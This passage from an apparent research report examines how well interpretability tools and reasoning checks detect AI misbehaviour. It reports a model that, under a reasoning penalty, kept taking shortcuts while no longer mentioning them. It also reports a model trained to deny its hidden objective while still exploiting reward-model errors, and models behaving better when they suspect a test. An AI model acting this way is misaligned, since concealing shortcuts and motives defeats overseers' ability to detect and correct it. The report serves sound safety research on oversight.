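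Thousands of such experiments tested three tools for interpreting a model's internal activity: activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and natural-language autoencoders, which describe that activity in words. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and predicted whether a proposed edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if the behaviour's frequency moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the frequency moved by at most 15.

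None of the tools improved the predictions. This was true for two target models and for predictors from three companies, and it remained true after another AI system spent a night trying to improve how the predictor used the tools.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest a reason why the same kinds of tool had succeeded on planted behaviours. A planted secret often shows up as a concept unrelated to the conversation, such as reward models when the topic is a recipe. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something already in the prompt, and the auditor needs to know which part of the prompt mattered. The tools' outputs usually included both the cause and the behaviour, but the natural-language autoencoder's outputs described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

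The researchers also tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They trained two models to predict how prompt edits would change their own and each other's behaviour. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Training improved self-prediction, but the researchers found no sign that it relied on information unavailable to the other model. This is another reason to test a model's explanations of its behaviour before relying on them.

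The experiments covered only tools that read activity without changing it, and only behaviours caused by something in the prompt that someone could edit. They provide weaker evidence about a broad objective such as pleasing reward models, which may not be triggered by any single phrase in the prompt. Still, even if planted behaviours are unrealistic, the results give little reason to expect today's internal tools to do better on natural ones.

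### When the check becomes part of training

A check can also stop working if developers train against it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) reports that in one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting credit without doing a task properly) to the model's written reasoning.

Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Counting only the shortcuts discussed in the reasoning would have greatly overstated how well the training had worked. Google cites this accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

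The model could avoid the penalty during training by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. Its written reasoning had been useful evidence because the reward didn't depend on what the reasoning revealed. Once the penalty applied to the reasoning, leaving out any mention of shortcuts became a proxy for good conduct, and training could teach the model to do that while it kept taking them.

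Sheshadri and colleagues produced the same effect on purpose by training the Llama version of the auditing-game model not to confess its objective. Before this training, automated questioning often got the model to reveal the objective. Afterwards, it almost never confessed, even when the questioner already knew the objective, but it exploited reward-model errors about as often as before. A developer could accidentally get the same result by training a model to deny bad motives in every safety interview.

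Internal tools may have the same weakness. If developers penalised a sparse autoencoder feature that represents reward-model errors, training might remove the behaviour or move it to parts of the network the feature doesn't cover. Google's account concerns only written reasoning, so it doesn't show how often that would happen.

Developers can still act on what a check finds. If written reasoning shows that a model cheats on programming tests, they can repair the tests so that cheating no longer earns a reward. This addresses the cause without training on the reasoning itself. They should then measure cheating directly, for instance with hidden tests that the model can't see. Using the same check to choose among many versions of a model has a similar but weaker effect to training against it, so it helps to save for the end at least one check that wasn't used in training or selection.

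### Internal evidence in system cards

Developers already use internal evidence in system cards, the documents they publish about how they tested a new model. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Anthropic used interpretability tools in the system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) and Claude Mythos 5 (2026) to investigate questions with no known answer. These included whether a model recognised, without saying so, that it was being tested, whether it was reasoning about its grader, and whether it had negative emotions that it didn't express.

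A model may behave better when it classifies a prompt as a likely test than it does in ordinary use, and its written answers may not show that it has done so. Orgad and colleagues say inspection is necessary in this kind of case. However, nobody can check the tool's results against the truth here. The cards present most of these findings with warnings about how far to trust them, which seems right given how the same kinds of tool performed on questions with known answers.

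A smaller case shows how such evidence can become testable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who developed the natural-language autoencoder, studied a model that received a wrong result from a calculator but reported the correct answer without mentioning the discrepancy. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out the sum while reading the question and reported its own answer.

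Claude Opus could guess the same explanation when Karvonen and colleagues gave it only a description of the behaviour. The internal evidence was therefore not needed to come up with the explanation, though it may have made it more credible. A tester could now check the explanation with queries. If it is right, the model being tested should report the calculator's wrong result on sums too hard for it to do while reading.
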